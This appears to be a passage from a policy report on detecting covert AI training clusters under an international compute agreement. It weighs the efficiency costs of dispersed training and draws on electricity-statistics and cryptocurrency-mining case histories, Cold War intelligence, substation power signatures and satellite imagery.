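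In May 2026 Rahman called Covenant-72B the largest published DiLoCo-type training run. It used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues and roughly a fortieth of the estimated compute for GPT-4. Twenty participants with eight chips each would draw less than 1 MW in total, so the run is weak evidence of how a 500 MW cluster split across ten sites would perform.

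The run also wasted work in a way that a state could avoid. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but the run used updates from only 16.9, partly because the organizers had to screen out poor or dishonest work. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organization coordinates distant sites, from decentralized training, which brings together many independent parties. A covert cluster belongs in the first group, so its owner doesn't need to check its own sites for cheating.

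In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, but were still a thousand times smaller. It considered much larger runs technically feasible and mainly doubted that volunteers could assemble enough chips. This doubt would not apply to a government that had already hidden several hundred thousand chips.

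### Hundreds or thousands of small sites

The losses are much greater with many tiny sites. Epoch AI interprets the results of Charles and colleagues to mean that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much computation as training at one. If computation grows by the same factor each time the number of sites is multiplied by eight, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as one, which Epoch AI calls a naive estimate.

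Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a simulator of training across sites just small enough to escape registration under MIRI's own draft agreement. Each site has no more than 16 H100-equivalents and an ordinary internet connection. For each number of sites, the simulator multiplies several efficiencies to get an overall figure. Exchanging data infrequently lowers efficiency by 2% to 10%, and compressing the data lowers it by about 1%. Most of the loss comes from averaging many copies of the model that have diverged.

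Dispersal also reduces efficiency because a small site can't hold a large model. The project then has to train a smaller model on much more text than would be ideal, which takes more computation than a single large site would need to reach the same quality. The next table uses the simulated efficiencies to calculate the computation needed relative to a single site, with and without this additional penalty.

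| Sites | Efficiency | Computation relative to one site | Including the small-model penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 60% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 34 | 37% | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 101 | 26% | 3.9 | 11 |
| 625 | 15% | 6.6 | 20 |

Rahman considers the last column too harsh where the imbalance is moderate, because developers often choose a smaller model to save on running it later. The third column is uncertain too. The simulator's main settings come from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, and some of the results apply them to 250 times as many copies. Epoch AI's rule of thumb gives 3.5 for 625 sites, about half Rahman's figure. The estimates are closer for seven or eight sites, at 1.7 from the simulator, 1.5 from Epoch AI and 1.35 from the largest models that Charles and colleagues tested with eight copies.

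The simulations led MIRI to change its draft. The original draft used only computing speed to define which clusters states must register. A site could therefore stay under the limit and still have enough memory for a large model, which makes distributed training more efficient. The revised definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to Rahman, this reduces the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. Ordinary research workstations and single AI servers are well below the limit.

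MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary published in April, says that the change nearly doubles an evader's cost and requires five times as many sites. The full report, published in May, repeats the fivefold increase in sites but puts the extra cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP model at roughly 50%. The later figure is probably the better one to use because the report states the assumptions behind it.

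Such a network would not be visible in electricity statistics at either size. Sixteen H100s in their servers draw about 20 kilowatts, so 34 sites would draw 0.7 MW, and five times as many would draw 3.5 MW. In the simulation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware, which would draw only about 96 MW. That load would have a less than even chance of being detected in Ireland's national total. The memory rule helps in other ways, because each additional site needs chips, money and staff, and is another place inspectors could find.

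### What the overhead does to the detection test

The overhead factor, k, is the energy that distributed training needs for a given result, divided by what a single site would need. It includes both the extra computation and the power that chips draw while they wait for data:

k = c × (1 + p × w),

where c is the computation relative to a single site, w is the waiting time per hour of computing, and p is the share of full power that a waiting site draws. Suppose that eight sites need 1.35 times as much computation, wait as long as Covenant-72B's participants did (0.058 hours per hour of computing) and draw half of full power while waiting. Then k is 1.35 × 1.029, or about 1.4. In this example almost all of the overhead comes from lost learning.

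The detection ratio in a test of the national total rises in proportion to the load. The ratio was 1.39 for the 500 MW cluster split evenly over ten independent regions. If the state adds enough chips to make up for an overhead factor of 1.3, the load rises to 650 MW and the ratio to 1.80. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this raises the detection probability from 40% to Φ(1.80 − 1.645), or 56%. The table also gives results for other values of k and for the American test that leaves out household sales.

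| Overhead factor | Average load | Detection ratio, ten-region country | Detection probability, ten-region country | Detection probability, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 500 MW | 1.39 | 40% | 7% |
| 1.05 | 525 MW | 1.45 | 42% | 7% |
| 1.3 | 650 MW | 1.80 | 56% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 750 MW | 2.08 | 67% | 8% |
| 2.0 | 1,000 MW | 2.77 | 87% | 9% |
| 6.0 | 3,000 MW | 8.31 | over 99% | 21% |

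In the ten-region country, the overhead partly offsets the drop in detection caused by dispersal. Testing each region separately detects a cluster located in a single region 97% of the time. For the national test to do as well against an evenly divided cluster, the overhead factor k would have to be about 2.5. Estimates for seven or eight sites range from 1.35 to 1.7, and with fast dedicated links k could be as low as 1.05, which would barely improve detection. In the United States, even a sixfold overhead leaves the cluster undetected about four times in five.

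All of this assumes that the state can get more chips. A covert project has only the chips it managed to hide, and it would probably run them all year wherever they were. Its load would then stay at 500 MW and the detection ratio at 1.39, but training would take longer or produce a weaker model. With an overhead factor of 1.3, the 10²⁷ FLOP run that takes 74 days on 500 MW of H100s at a single site would take 96 days if dispersed. In 74 days, the dispersed chips could do the equivalent of 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the cluster would otherwise stand idle for part of the year, a longer run does increase its annual consumption, even without new chips.

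It is more realistic to assume a fixed stock of chips, since hidden chips are scarce and electricity for them is comparatively easy to get. An inspector should therefore not count on dispersal to raise the load. Dispersal does reliably reduce how much training the hidden chips can do. With an overhead factor of 6, a million dispersed H100-equivalents would accomplish about as much as 170,000 at one site.

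The lost time matters less under an agreement than it would in an open race. When chips, software and budgets improve quickly, a project that starts later with better equipment soon overtakes a long training run. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

longest run = 1 / (growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of investment).

At recent growth rates, this gives a limit of about four and a half months. If an agreement slowed growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for investment, the limit would be 740 days. The 74-day run would then fit within the limit even with a sixfold overhead, which would stretch it to 444 days. But a run of that length gives the inspector time to act. In the earlier example of monthly testing, a single-site cluster could finish almost four runs before the alarm, while a cluster with a sixfold overhead would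 be only two-thirds of the way through its first.

### Work that disperses easily

Training a large model from scratch is the hardest kind of AI work to disperse, but a covert project would do other kinds too. Inference, which means running a finished model, needs almost no communication between sites because each site keeps its own copy of the model and answers its own requests. Small experiments are just as easy to disperse, provided each fits at one site, since researchers only need to send code and data and collect the results. k is therefore close to 1 for both inference and small experiments.

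Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than initial training but harder than inference. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so the sites don't have to stay synchronized. Epoch AI cites INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers trained it this way on more than 800 machines in different places. The machines that generated attempts did about four times as much computing as those that updated the model. Epoch AI also expects much of a very large cluster's computing to go to generating attempts and artificial training data, both of which are easier to spread out than initial training.

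A project's overall overhead therefore depends on its mix of work. If 30% of its computing went to initial training with an overhead factor of 1.5, and the rest could be dispersed with no loss of efficiency, the overall factor would be 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.15. Even if the state added chips to offset this loss, the detection probability in the ten-region country would rise only from 40% to 48%.

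## What have past unreported loads shown?

National demand figures helped officials in Kazakhstan recognize a large undeclared computing load in 2021, after cryptocurrency miners had moved in and consumption had grown about three times as fast as usual. But officials could not use the figures to locate the miners. In most other known cases, investigators relied on local evidence, such as voltage drops, meter checks, tips from the public and photographs of power lines.

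Nobody has yet had to search for a covert AI cluster, because no agreement forbids one. The closest available comparison is cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to solve puzzles for new coins. The machines run day and night, and electricity is their main operating cost. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) describes sites with 10,000 to 20,000 machines, and the largest have as many as 100,000. The machines hardly need to communicate, so miners can spread them over any number of buildings without the efficiency losses that AI training suffers when it is distributed.

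### Kazakhstan's sudden growth

China cracked down on crypto mining in 2021, and many miners moved their machines to Kazakhstan. According to The Astana Times' *Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry*, Kazakhstan's share of the world's Bitcoin mining rose from 6% in January to 18% by October. Fifty mining data centers operated legally, and an unknown number of others had not registered.

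On September 30, the Government of Kazakhstan (2021) announced that the grid operator, KEGOC, had seen electricity consumption rise 7% in a year and attributed the increase to cryptocurrency mining. Five weeks later, the vice minister of energy put the growth over ten months at about 8%, or 1,000 to 1,200 MW. He called it abnormal because demand had usually grown by no more than 1% or 2% a year.

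Growth for the full year was lower, at 6.1%, according to KOREM's *Kazakhstan's Energy Minister Discusses Crypto-Mining and Its Impact on the Power System*. The average before that was 2%. Kazakhstan used about 107 TWh in 2020, so the extra 4.1 percentage points come to 4.4 TWh, which is what a 500 MW cluster uses in a year. If the country's residual has a standard deviation of 1%, the excess is about four standard deviations. If it is 2%, the excess is about two, which is enough for an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate but not at 1%.

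KEGOC estimated that miners drew no more than 1,000 MW, according to The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan’s Power Shortages* (2021). That estimate is consistent with an average excess of 500 MW if many miners arrived partway through the year.

The growth rate alone was not enough to identify the cause, because economies were recovering from the pandemic in 2021 and Chinese demand grew by 10.3%. Kazakh officials had good reason to suspect miners, since they knew miners were arriving from China, but the power shortage also gave officials a motive to blame them. The Diplomat notes that power plants were down for repairs and that the lost output exceeded the miners' estimated consumption. According to Qazaq Green's *Mining Gambit* (2022), KEGOC itself named frequent power plant accidents and rising consumption as main causes of the shortage. In a country with spare generating capacity, the same growth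 might have attracted little attention.

Finding the sites took longer. In late October the president ordered officials to speed up the search for unregistered miners. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining* reports that teams from the energy ministry and the police shut down 34 illegal sites in four regions between February 18 and 20, 2022, almost five months after the September announcement. The sites had a combined capacity of 202 MW, or about 6 MW each, and officials said illegal mining continued in every region.

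By March, inspectors had found more than 100 illegal farms. According to OCCRP's *Kazakhstan Arrests 23 for Running Crypto Crime Ring*, their operators included a former chairman of the state gas company and a former head of the national police's drug-crime department.

Narikbaeva's *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms* reports a later case, in which power companies in East Kazakhstan secretly sold miners electricity meant for households and social facilities. The scheme lasted two years and supplied more than 50 MW (the article gives megawatt-hours, presumably by mistake). That is about 0.4% of national demand, far too little to stand out in the country's total. The financial police and the security service exposed the scheme.

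### Iran's long search

Iran's government has been hunting for illegal cryptocurrency miners for more than five years. By May 2021, it was already using spies to look for machines in homes and mosques. That month, the country's 50 licensed mining centers drew 209 MW, and 85% of mining was unlicensed, according to Fortune (2021). If the 85% refers to electricity use, unlicensed miners drew about 1,200 MW.

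Four years later, an official at the state power company, Tavanir, said mining used nearly 2,000 MW, or about 5% of consumption (Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025)). The 5% figure is consistent with Iran's average load of roughly 40,000 MW. The same 2,000 MW is less than 3% of the summer peak of more than 70,000 MW.

The best evidence for the size of Iran's illegal mining load came from an internet outage linked to the 2025 conflict with Israel, when national consumption fell by 2,400 MW. Miners need the internet to submit their results, and Tavanir attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal machines shutting down. That is about 2.7 kilowatts (kW) per machine, within the usual range of 2 to 3.5 kW. But the conflict may also have closed shops, offices and factories, so miners may not account for the whole drop. WANA's *Iran ranks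 fourth in global cryptocurrency mining* cites a lower official estimate of 427,000 machines and 1,400 MW.

Local evidence revealed much smaller loads. In the southern city of Ahvaz, 108 machines in an abandoned factory caused voltage drops, and residents complained. At 2 to 3.5 kW each, the machines drew 220 to 380 kW in total, less than a hundred-thousandth of Iran's average load. Tavanir also runs a public reporting line and pays up to $2,300 for a tip.

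Even so, many small sites escaped detection. WANA reports that investigators in Tehran Province had found 104 farms with 1,465 machines, which together drew 3.4 MW, only 0.2% of the estimated national mining load. The average farm had 14 machines and drew 32 kW, somewhat more than the largest AI cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. In June 2026 officials were still warning about illegal mining and offering rewards, according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026).

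### Malaysia's stolen electricity

In Malaysia the main problem is theft. Miners tamper with or bypass their meters, so their consumption ends up in the utility's losses instead of its sales. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), found 13,827 premises that had used electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025. The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025) puts the cost at 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion.

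TNB's figures are in money, but the load can be roughly estimated by assuming an electricity price. At 0.50 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the stolen electricity comes to 9.1 TWh over five years and eight months, an average of about 180 MW. Prices between 0.40 and 0.60 ringgit give 150 to 230 MW. The average load is about 1% of Malaysia's demand, excluding miners TNB never found.

TNB and the authorities detected 610 mining cases in 2018 and 2,397 in 2024, according to Malay Mail (2025). The police, the energy regulator, the anti-corruption agency and local councils took part in the raids, and the public made an average of 340 complaints a month about mining. The increase in cases could reflect more mining, more searching or both.

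TNB also looks for gaps between the electricity it supplies to a neighborhood and the amount customers' meters record. The average loss per mining site was about 330,000 ringgit, or 660,000 kilowatt-hours at the assumed price. A farm drawing 50 kW would take a year and a half to use that much. Smart meters may help TNB find miners sooner. TNB reports 5,133 cases among customers with smart meters from 2021 to 2025, with losses of 41 million ringgit, or 8,000 ringgit per case. These cases may include small thefts unrelated to mining, so the lower average loss does not prove that the meters caught miners sooner.

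### The American miners nobody counted

Cryptocurrency mining in the United States was mostly legal, yet the government did not know how much electricity it used. The EIA compiled a list of 137 sites from company reports, trade publications, news articles and miners' replies to members of Congress. It could find the maximum demand of only 101 sites, which totaled 10,275 MW, and had both location and capacity for just 52.

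The EIA based one estimate of actual consumption on figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which infers Bitcoin's electricity use from the network's total computing speed and assumptions about the machines miners use. The center's estimates for 2023 ranged from 67 to 240 TWh worldwide. The EIA assumed that the United States still had the 38% share of mining it had in January 2022, which gave 25 to 91 TWh, or 0.6% to 2.3% of national demand. These two figures differ by 66 TWh, an average of 7,500 MW, which is as much as fifteen 500 MW clusters would draw. The EIA also estimated that the sites on its list would use about 70 TWh a year if they ran at 80% of their maximum demand.

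National sales figures could not have settled the question. If the load had built up evenly from 2020 to 2023, it would have added only 23 TWh a year even at the high estimate, less than half the 52 TWh needed to trigger an alarm.

Plant-level figures were clearer. The EIA identified five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania that supplied miners. Their combined output rose sharply from 2021, and a growing share went to direct use on site. But the agency needed press articles and company reports to learn which plants to examine.

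Cryptocurrency mining can also replace an older industrial load. The operators of two mining facilities at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, say each could need up to 500 MW. An analyst who compared the region's demand before the smelter closed with demand after the miners arrived might see much less growth than the mining load.

The EIA planned a mandatory monthly survey of cryptocurrency miners for February to July 2024 but discontinued it. Blockchaining's *The Federal Government Still Does Not Know How Much Electricity Crypto Mining Uses*, an anonymous web article, says that mining companies sued, and that the agency then withdrew the survey on March 1 and agreed to destroy the data it had collected. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of mining sites as an option for the federal government.

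### Measuring the Soviet enrichment plants

During the Cold War, American analysts tried to estimate how much electricity the Soviet Union's hidden enrichment plants used. The plants enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which needs a great deal of power. A plant's output was proportional to the power it used, so a reliable estimate of that power would help analysts work out how much bomb material the plant could make.

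The CIA tried two methods for the Urals, an industrial region with several atomic sites. Its economists estimated how much electricity the region generated and subtracted ordinary consumption, much as an inspector would use a residual to look for a cluster. Charles Reeves, who had worked as a power dispatcher in Boston, traced the lines and power stations that served each site. Lowenhaupt, in *The Decryption of a Picture*, recalls that managers doubted whether either method would work. (Henry Lowenhaupt was Reeves's colleague at the CIA.)

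Estimating a hidden load by subtraction requires an accurate figure for ordinary consumption. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, which drew on satellite photographs, put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW. If the power stations averaged two-thirds of that, they supplied 4,300 MW. With 1,000 MW going to an enrichment plant, a 10% error in the figure for the other 3,300 MW would shift the estimate for the plant by a third. The Soviet authorities classified information on electricity in the Urals and censored published articles.

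Reeves's main source was a photograph in the July 1958 issue of the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. It showed the control room of the Urals grid, with a wall-sized diagram of power stations, substations and the lines between them. Censors had taped over the names and meters. Reeves recognized one hydroelectric station by the arrangement of its lines, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. He then worked outward, matching the generator symbols with numbers that a British delegation had noted on a visit.

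Reeves filled the gaps with about 100 Soviet newspaper and journal references, reports from returning prisoners of war, and photographs taken from the ground and from balloons. One Soviet book gave the length of a line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. When he measured that distance along the railroad, the endpoint was Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant.

In April 1959, eight months after he began with the picture, Reeves estimated the plant's supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. That July, a U-2 spy plane photographed the site, and analysts concluded from its substations and power lines that his estimate was about 10% too high. That is remarkably accurate for work based on a censored photograph, although the analysts' figure was also an estimate rather than a meter reading.

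Reeves had measured the supply to a plant whose location the CIA already knew, but the agency first had to find another enrichment plant, near Tomsk in Siberia. According to Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods*, a German prisoner of war who had worked there as a tailor reported that 12,000 prisoners had gone to work in a fenced area in 1949. In 1956 a CIA officer obtained a fur hat from a former resident of Tomsk, and laboratories found traces of slightly enriched uranium on it. A U-2 photographed the plant in August 1957, eight years after the prisoners arrived. Its enrichment buildings were about a sixth the size of those at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which drew about 2,000 MW, so they may have needed some 330 MW.

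Accurate power estimates did not reveal how much uranium the plants produced. Bukharin explains in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power entering the diffusion plants but was very uncertain about their efficiency. It also missed the Soviet move to centrifuges, which enrich uranium with far less electricity. A pilot centrifuge plant opened in 1957 at Novouralsk, the site whose power supply Reeves was about to measure. In 1964, the year the Soviets finished a full industrial plant, American analysts still judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely. An inspector who knows a cluster's load but not which chips it uses could similarly misjudge how much computing it does.

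### Private miners and a state's own cluster

The table compares the cases. The loads are official or expert estimates, except for Malaysia's, which depends on the assumed electricity price.

| Case | Estimated load | Share of demand | Evidence of the total load | Evidence that located sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 2021 | up to 1,000–1,200 MW | about 7–8% | National demand growth | Inspections and police work |
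| Iran, 2025 | 1,400–2,400 MW | about 4–6% | Fall in national load during an internet outage | Tips, voltage drops, unusual local use |
| Malaysia, 2020–2025 | 150–230 MW | about 1% | Sum of the thefts found | Complaints, meter checks, raids |
| United States, 2023 | 2,900–10,400 MW | 0.6–2.3% | Bitcoin's total computing speed | Company and press reports |
| Verkh Neyvinsk, 1959 | 1,000 MW | about 15% of Urals capacity | Power lines and generating stations | Plant already known |

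Kazakhstan is the only case in which growth in national demand was the main evidence of a hidden load. The load was large compared with the country's demand, it appeared within months, and officials already knew of a likely cause. In Iran, national load data helped to show how much electricity cryptocurrency miners used, but the government was already looking for them.

Private miners were hiding from governments that controlled the grid and could send in the police, whereas a state hiding a cluster from foreign inspectors would have the grid operator's cooperation. It could build a proper substation and pay for its electricity, so neighbors wouldn't see their lights dim and meter checks would find no missing power. The closest mining case is the power companies' scheme in East Kazakhstan, because the suppliers cooperated with the hidden users. Even there, the security service helped expose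 the scheme, but it would be protecting a cluster that belonged to the state.

Informers would also take much greater risks. An Iranian who reports an illegal farm can collect a reward, but someone who reports a secret state project may go to prison. According to Bukharin, soldiers who built Soviet nuclear sites signed 25-year nondisclosure agreements, and the authorities sent released prisoners to remote regions. Some information still reached the West, as the tailor's account shows, but it could take years to arrive.

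Anyone can also estimate the Bitcoin network's total computing speed from public data, so analysts knew roughly how much mining there was before they found the sites. An AI cluster would leave no such public trace. The nearest equivalent is a count of AI chips produced and sold, which shows how many are unaccounted for but not whether they are running. An internet outage would not necessarily stop a covert cluster either, because chips at one site can keep training over their own network.

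A state's cluster might be easier to find in one respect, because its sites would be larger. Five sites of 100 MW would each be about 17 times as large as the average farm that Kazakh inspectors closed in February 2022, and 3,000 times as large as the average one found in Tehran Province. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces. Large sites need more staff, deliveries and construction work, which are harder to hide than a few machines in an empty shop.

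### The cases missing from the record

The known cases are a biased sample because nobody can list the loads that stayed hidden. Large, careless or disruptive users are more likely to be discovered than those who paid their bills and had a suitable grid connection. The Soviet centrifuges are a rare case that analysts missed at the time but historians could examine later. Bukharin adds that some Soviet weapons facilities without distinctive features also seem to have escaped detection.

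The bias makes estimates of discovery time too short. If investigators have a 10% chance each year of finding any hidden site, after five years they will have found 41% of the sites, in an average of 2.8 years. The average for all sites is ten years, but most of the slow cases are not yet in the record.

False alarms are probably missing from the published record too, because an analyst who suspects a hidden load and then finds a new steel mill has little reason to publish the mistake. Kazakhstan's success therefore can't show how often a similar jump in demand has an ordinary cause.

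## What would reveal sites that the statistics miss?

A 50 MW site is far too small to show up in a province's total, but it is a large load for a single substation, so grid-operator records can reveal it. Satellites can find big sites without the host state's permission, but they become unreliable somewhere below 10 MW. Splitting a cluster across several locations makes each site harder to spot but gives inspectors more sites to find.

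### The balance at a substation

A substation takes electricity from high-voltage lines, lowers the voltage and sends it out along feeders, the lines that serve a district or an industrial estate. Meters record how much energy enters the substation, and often how much enters each feeder. With these records and the customers' meter readings, an inspector can repeat the national energy balance on a much smaller scale:

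unexplained energy = energy entering − customers' metered use − estimated losses.

Suppose an average of 120 MW enters a substation. Customers' meters account for 66 MW and engineers expect losses of 4 MW, so 50 MW is going to an unrecorded user. If the substation's meter is accurate to 0.5% and the estimate of losses could be off by a quarter, the combined error is √(0.6² + 1²), or about 1.2 MW. The unrecorded load is more than 40 times this error, and even a 10 MW load would be about nine times the error. By comparison, 50 MW is only 0.05% of Guangdong's average demand of about 103,000 MW.

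According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the local utility put the capacity of one substation at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis at 8 MW and another at 150 MW. A 50 MW load would need about six times the capacity of the first or a third of the capacity of the second. A third substation looked about as big as the second in satellite images, which suggested that it could also supply 150 MW. The utility's announced plans were consistent with that estimate. Inspectors could also compare the size of a substation with the operator's records. If the records show 20 MW going through equipment that looks big enough for 150 MW, the operator should have to explain why.

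Substation balances also have errors. Operators sometimes switch a feeder from one substation to another during repairs, and a utility may list a customer under the wrong substation. Either one creates a surplus at one substation and a matching deficit at its neighbor, so inspectors should add the two balances together to see whether they cancel before investigating.

If the utility bills the cluster as an ordinary customer, this balance shows no gap, just like the national one. But the cluster is then in the utility's billing records, which list few very large customers. Given its average demand, Guangdong can have at most about 2,000 customers that average 50 MW or more, and the true number must be far lower because homes, shops and small factories use much of the electricity. Inspectors could go through the list of large customers and ask what each one makes.

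### Customers that run day and night

Computing draws nearly the same power at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. Engineers measure this steadiness by the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. A planning model in *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) assumes 90% for data centers, so a site that peaks at 50 MW would average 45 MW. (The 60% to 80% used earlier compares average load with the capacity a site was built for, which it may never reach.)

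A steady load is easiest to notice when other customers are using the least electricity. If a substation normally supplies 60 MW in the afternoon and 30 MW at night, a new 50 MW load raises the afternoon figure by 83% and the night figure by 167%. Inspectors with hourly records should therefore look first at the hours of the week with the lowest demand.

Many ordinary customers also have flat loads. Besides smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners, Koopmanschap and Barten list chemical plants, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges, and large hospitals and university campuses. The number of possible customers grows quickly as the load shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Supermarkets and hotels use as much power as a 1 MW computing site, but far less than 50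 MW. At 50 MW, the alternatives are mostly heavy industry, which needs raw materials and ships a product that inspectors can ask to see.

### The rhythm of training

A training cluster's power use rises and falls about once a second, as its chips alternate between computing together at high power and exchanging their results at lower power. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, power drops by roughly 30% during each exchange. A cluster that answers users' requests doesn't have this synchronized pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

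The beat's frequency also drifts, since every chip waits for the slowest one and hardware slows as it heats up or develops faults. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a method from passive sonar. They split five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measure the strength of each frequency in each piece. A program then looks for a strong frequency that changes gradually from one piece to the next.

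When the operator made no attempt to hide, this method detected 96% to 100% of simulated training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, depending on how much the beat wandered. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady beat but only 23% of runs whose beat wandered moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Utility meters that record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour would be useless for this.

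Kimpson and colleagues also tested operators who tried to disguise their training. The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of the five-minute observations. But the evidence accumulated over a full day, and the test caught 87% of these runs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. For nearly all of the rest, longer monitoring wouldn't help, because the evidence didn't grow with time.

In small training experiments, the disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after careful tuning. Another disguise required 267% more, and the test still detected every run within six hours. With 93% more computation, a 10²⁷ FLOP run that takes 74 days on 500 MW of H100s would take 143 days. This estimate is rough because the experiments used a model with 30 million parameters, and the penalty could differ for a frontier model.

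The researchers had no measurements from a real facility, so all the power readings came from a simulation. The method works only for synchronous training, in which the chips keep in step, and it needs a meter at a site inspectors already know about, so it can't search a country for hidden sites. It could help inspectors decide whether a suspicious customer with a flat load is training AI. But other machinery with a regular cycle can also trigger it, so an alarm would be a reason to inspect the site.

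Tests on real hardware have so far been much smaller. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A program that had learned only from permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Inspectors would have to supervise the initial recording of permitted work closely, because a corrupted recording can make the program miss training without warning. They would also need access to individual chips, so the method is suited to declared data centers.

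### Sites that rise and fall together

When several sites train one model, their loads may move together, and grid operators could look for this in data they already collect. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, use the power readings that substations send to the control room every second. They calculate how much of the variation across all the substations a single shared pattern can explain. If N substations have equal variation and every pair has a correlation of ρ, that share is

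(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N.

One method measures how much of the variation in substation loads follows a single common pattern. The share is 33% for three independent substations and 87% for three with a pairwise correlation of 0.8. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test raises an alarm if the share stays high, and the calculation of the share also identifies which substations follow the pattern. In a simulated grid with three AI data centers, the method separated synchronized periods from normal ones far better than chance.

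Chaudhary and colleagues designed this method to help operators plan their reserves, so they monitor only substations that serve known data centers. Searching a whole grid would be much harder. Suppose that five of 1,000 substations have loads with a correlation of 0.8, and all the others are independent. The shared pattern explains 0.42% of the total variation. With 30 readings per substation, as in the simulation, chance would produce a pattern that explains about 4.6%, which would hide the five sites. With an hour of readings, chance would produce only about 0.23%, and the five sites would stand out if their loads stayed correlated for the whole hour. Loads at real substations also change together because of weather and daily routines, and an analyst would have to remove those effects first.

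Chaudhary and colleagues assume that data exchanges between sites during training raise power for 10 to 30 seconds, while Kimpson and colleagues assume that they lower it for a fraction of a second. Readings taken once a second could capture the rises but would mostly miss the dips. Measurements from real multi-site training would be needed to settle which assumption is more accurate. Sites that exchange data only every 20 minutes, as in the Covenant-72B run, would also give an analyst far fewer shared power changes to find.

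### What satellites can detect

An inspector without access to grid records can look at buildings from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment with rows of fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Some data centers lack one of these. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips.

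The available evidence on how size affects detection comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that searches satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They attribute the difference to cooling, because large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, where a cooling tower would be unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have one. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel.

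Four small sites are too few to give a reliable detection rate. If the program's true detection rate below 10 MW were 53%, it would still miss all four about one time in twenty. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the size below which detection fails could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites there were. If there were 20, detecting all of them would be compatible with a true rate as low as 86%.

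The next table applies this to a 500 MW cluster of H100s. Its third column compares each site with the larger substation at Colossus.

| Sites | Average load per site | Share of a 150 MW substation | H100s per site | Compared with the 10 MW mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 MW | 67% | 78,000 | Ten times as large |
| 20 | 25 MW | 17% | 19,500 | Two and a half times as large |
| 50 | 10 MW | 7% | 7,800 | At the mark |

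Based on Clymer's results, a satellite search should find sites of the first two sizes if they look like ordinary data centers. If the cluster is split across 50 sites, each one is at the limit of what we can infer from the sample. The sample is also weak evidence about buildings that a state has tried to hide.

False alarms matter here as much as they do in statistical tests. If a program screened 100,000 industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would need to look more closely at about 1,000 buildings. Electricity records could shorten that list, since most of those buildings would not draw 10 MW around the clock.

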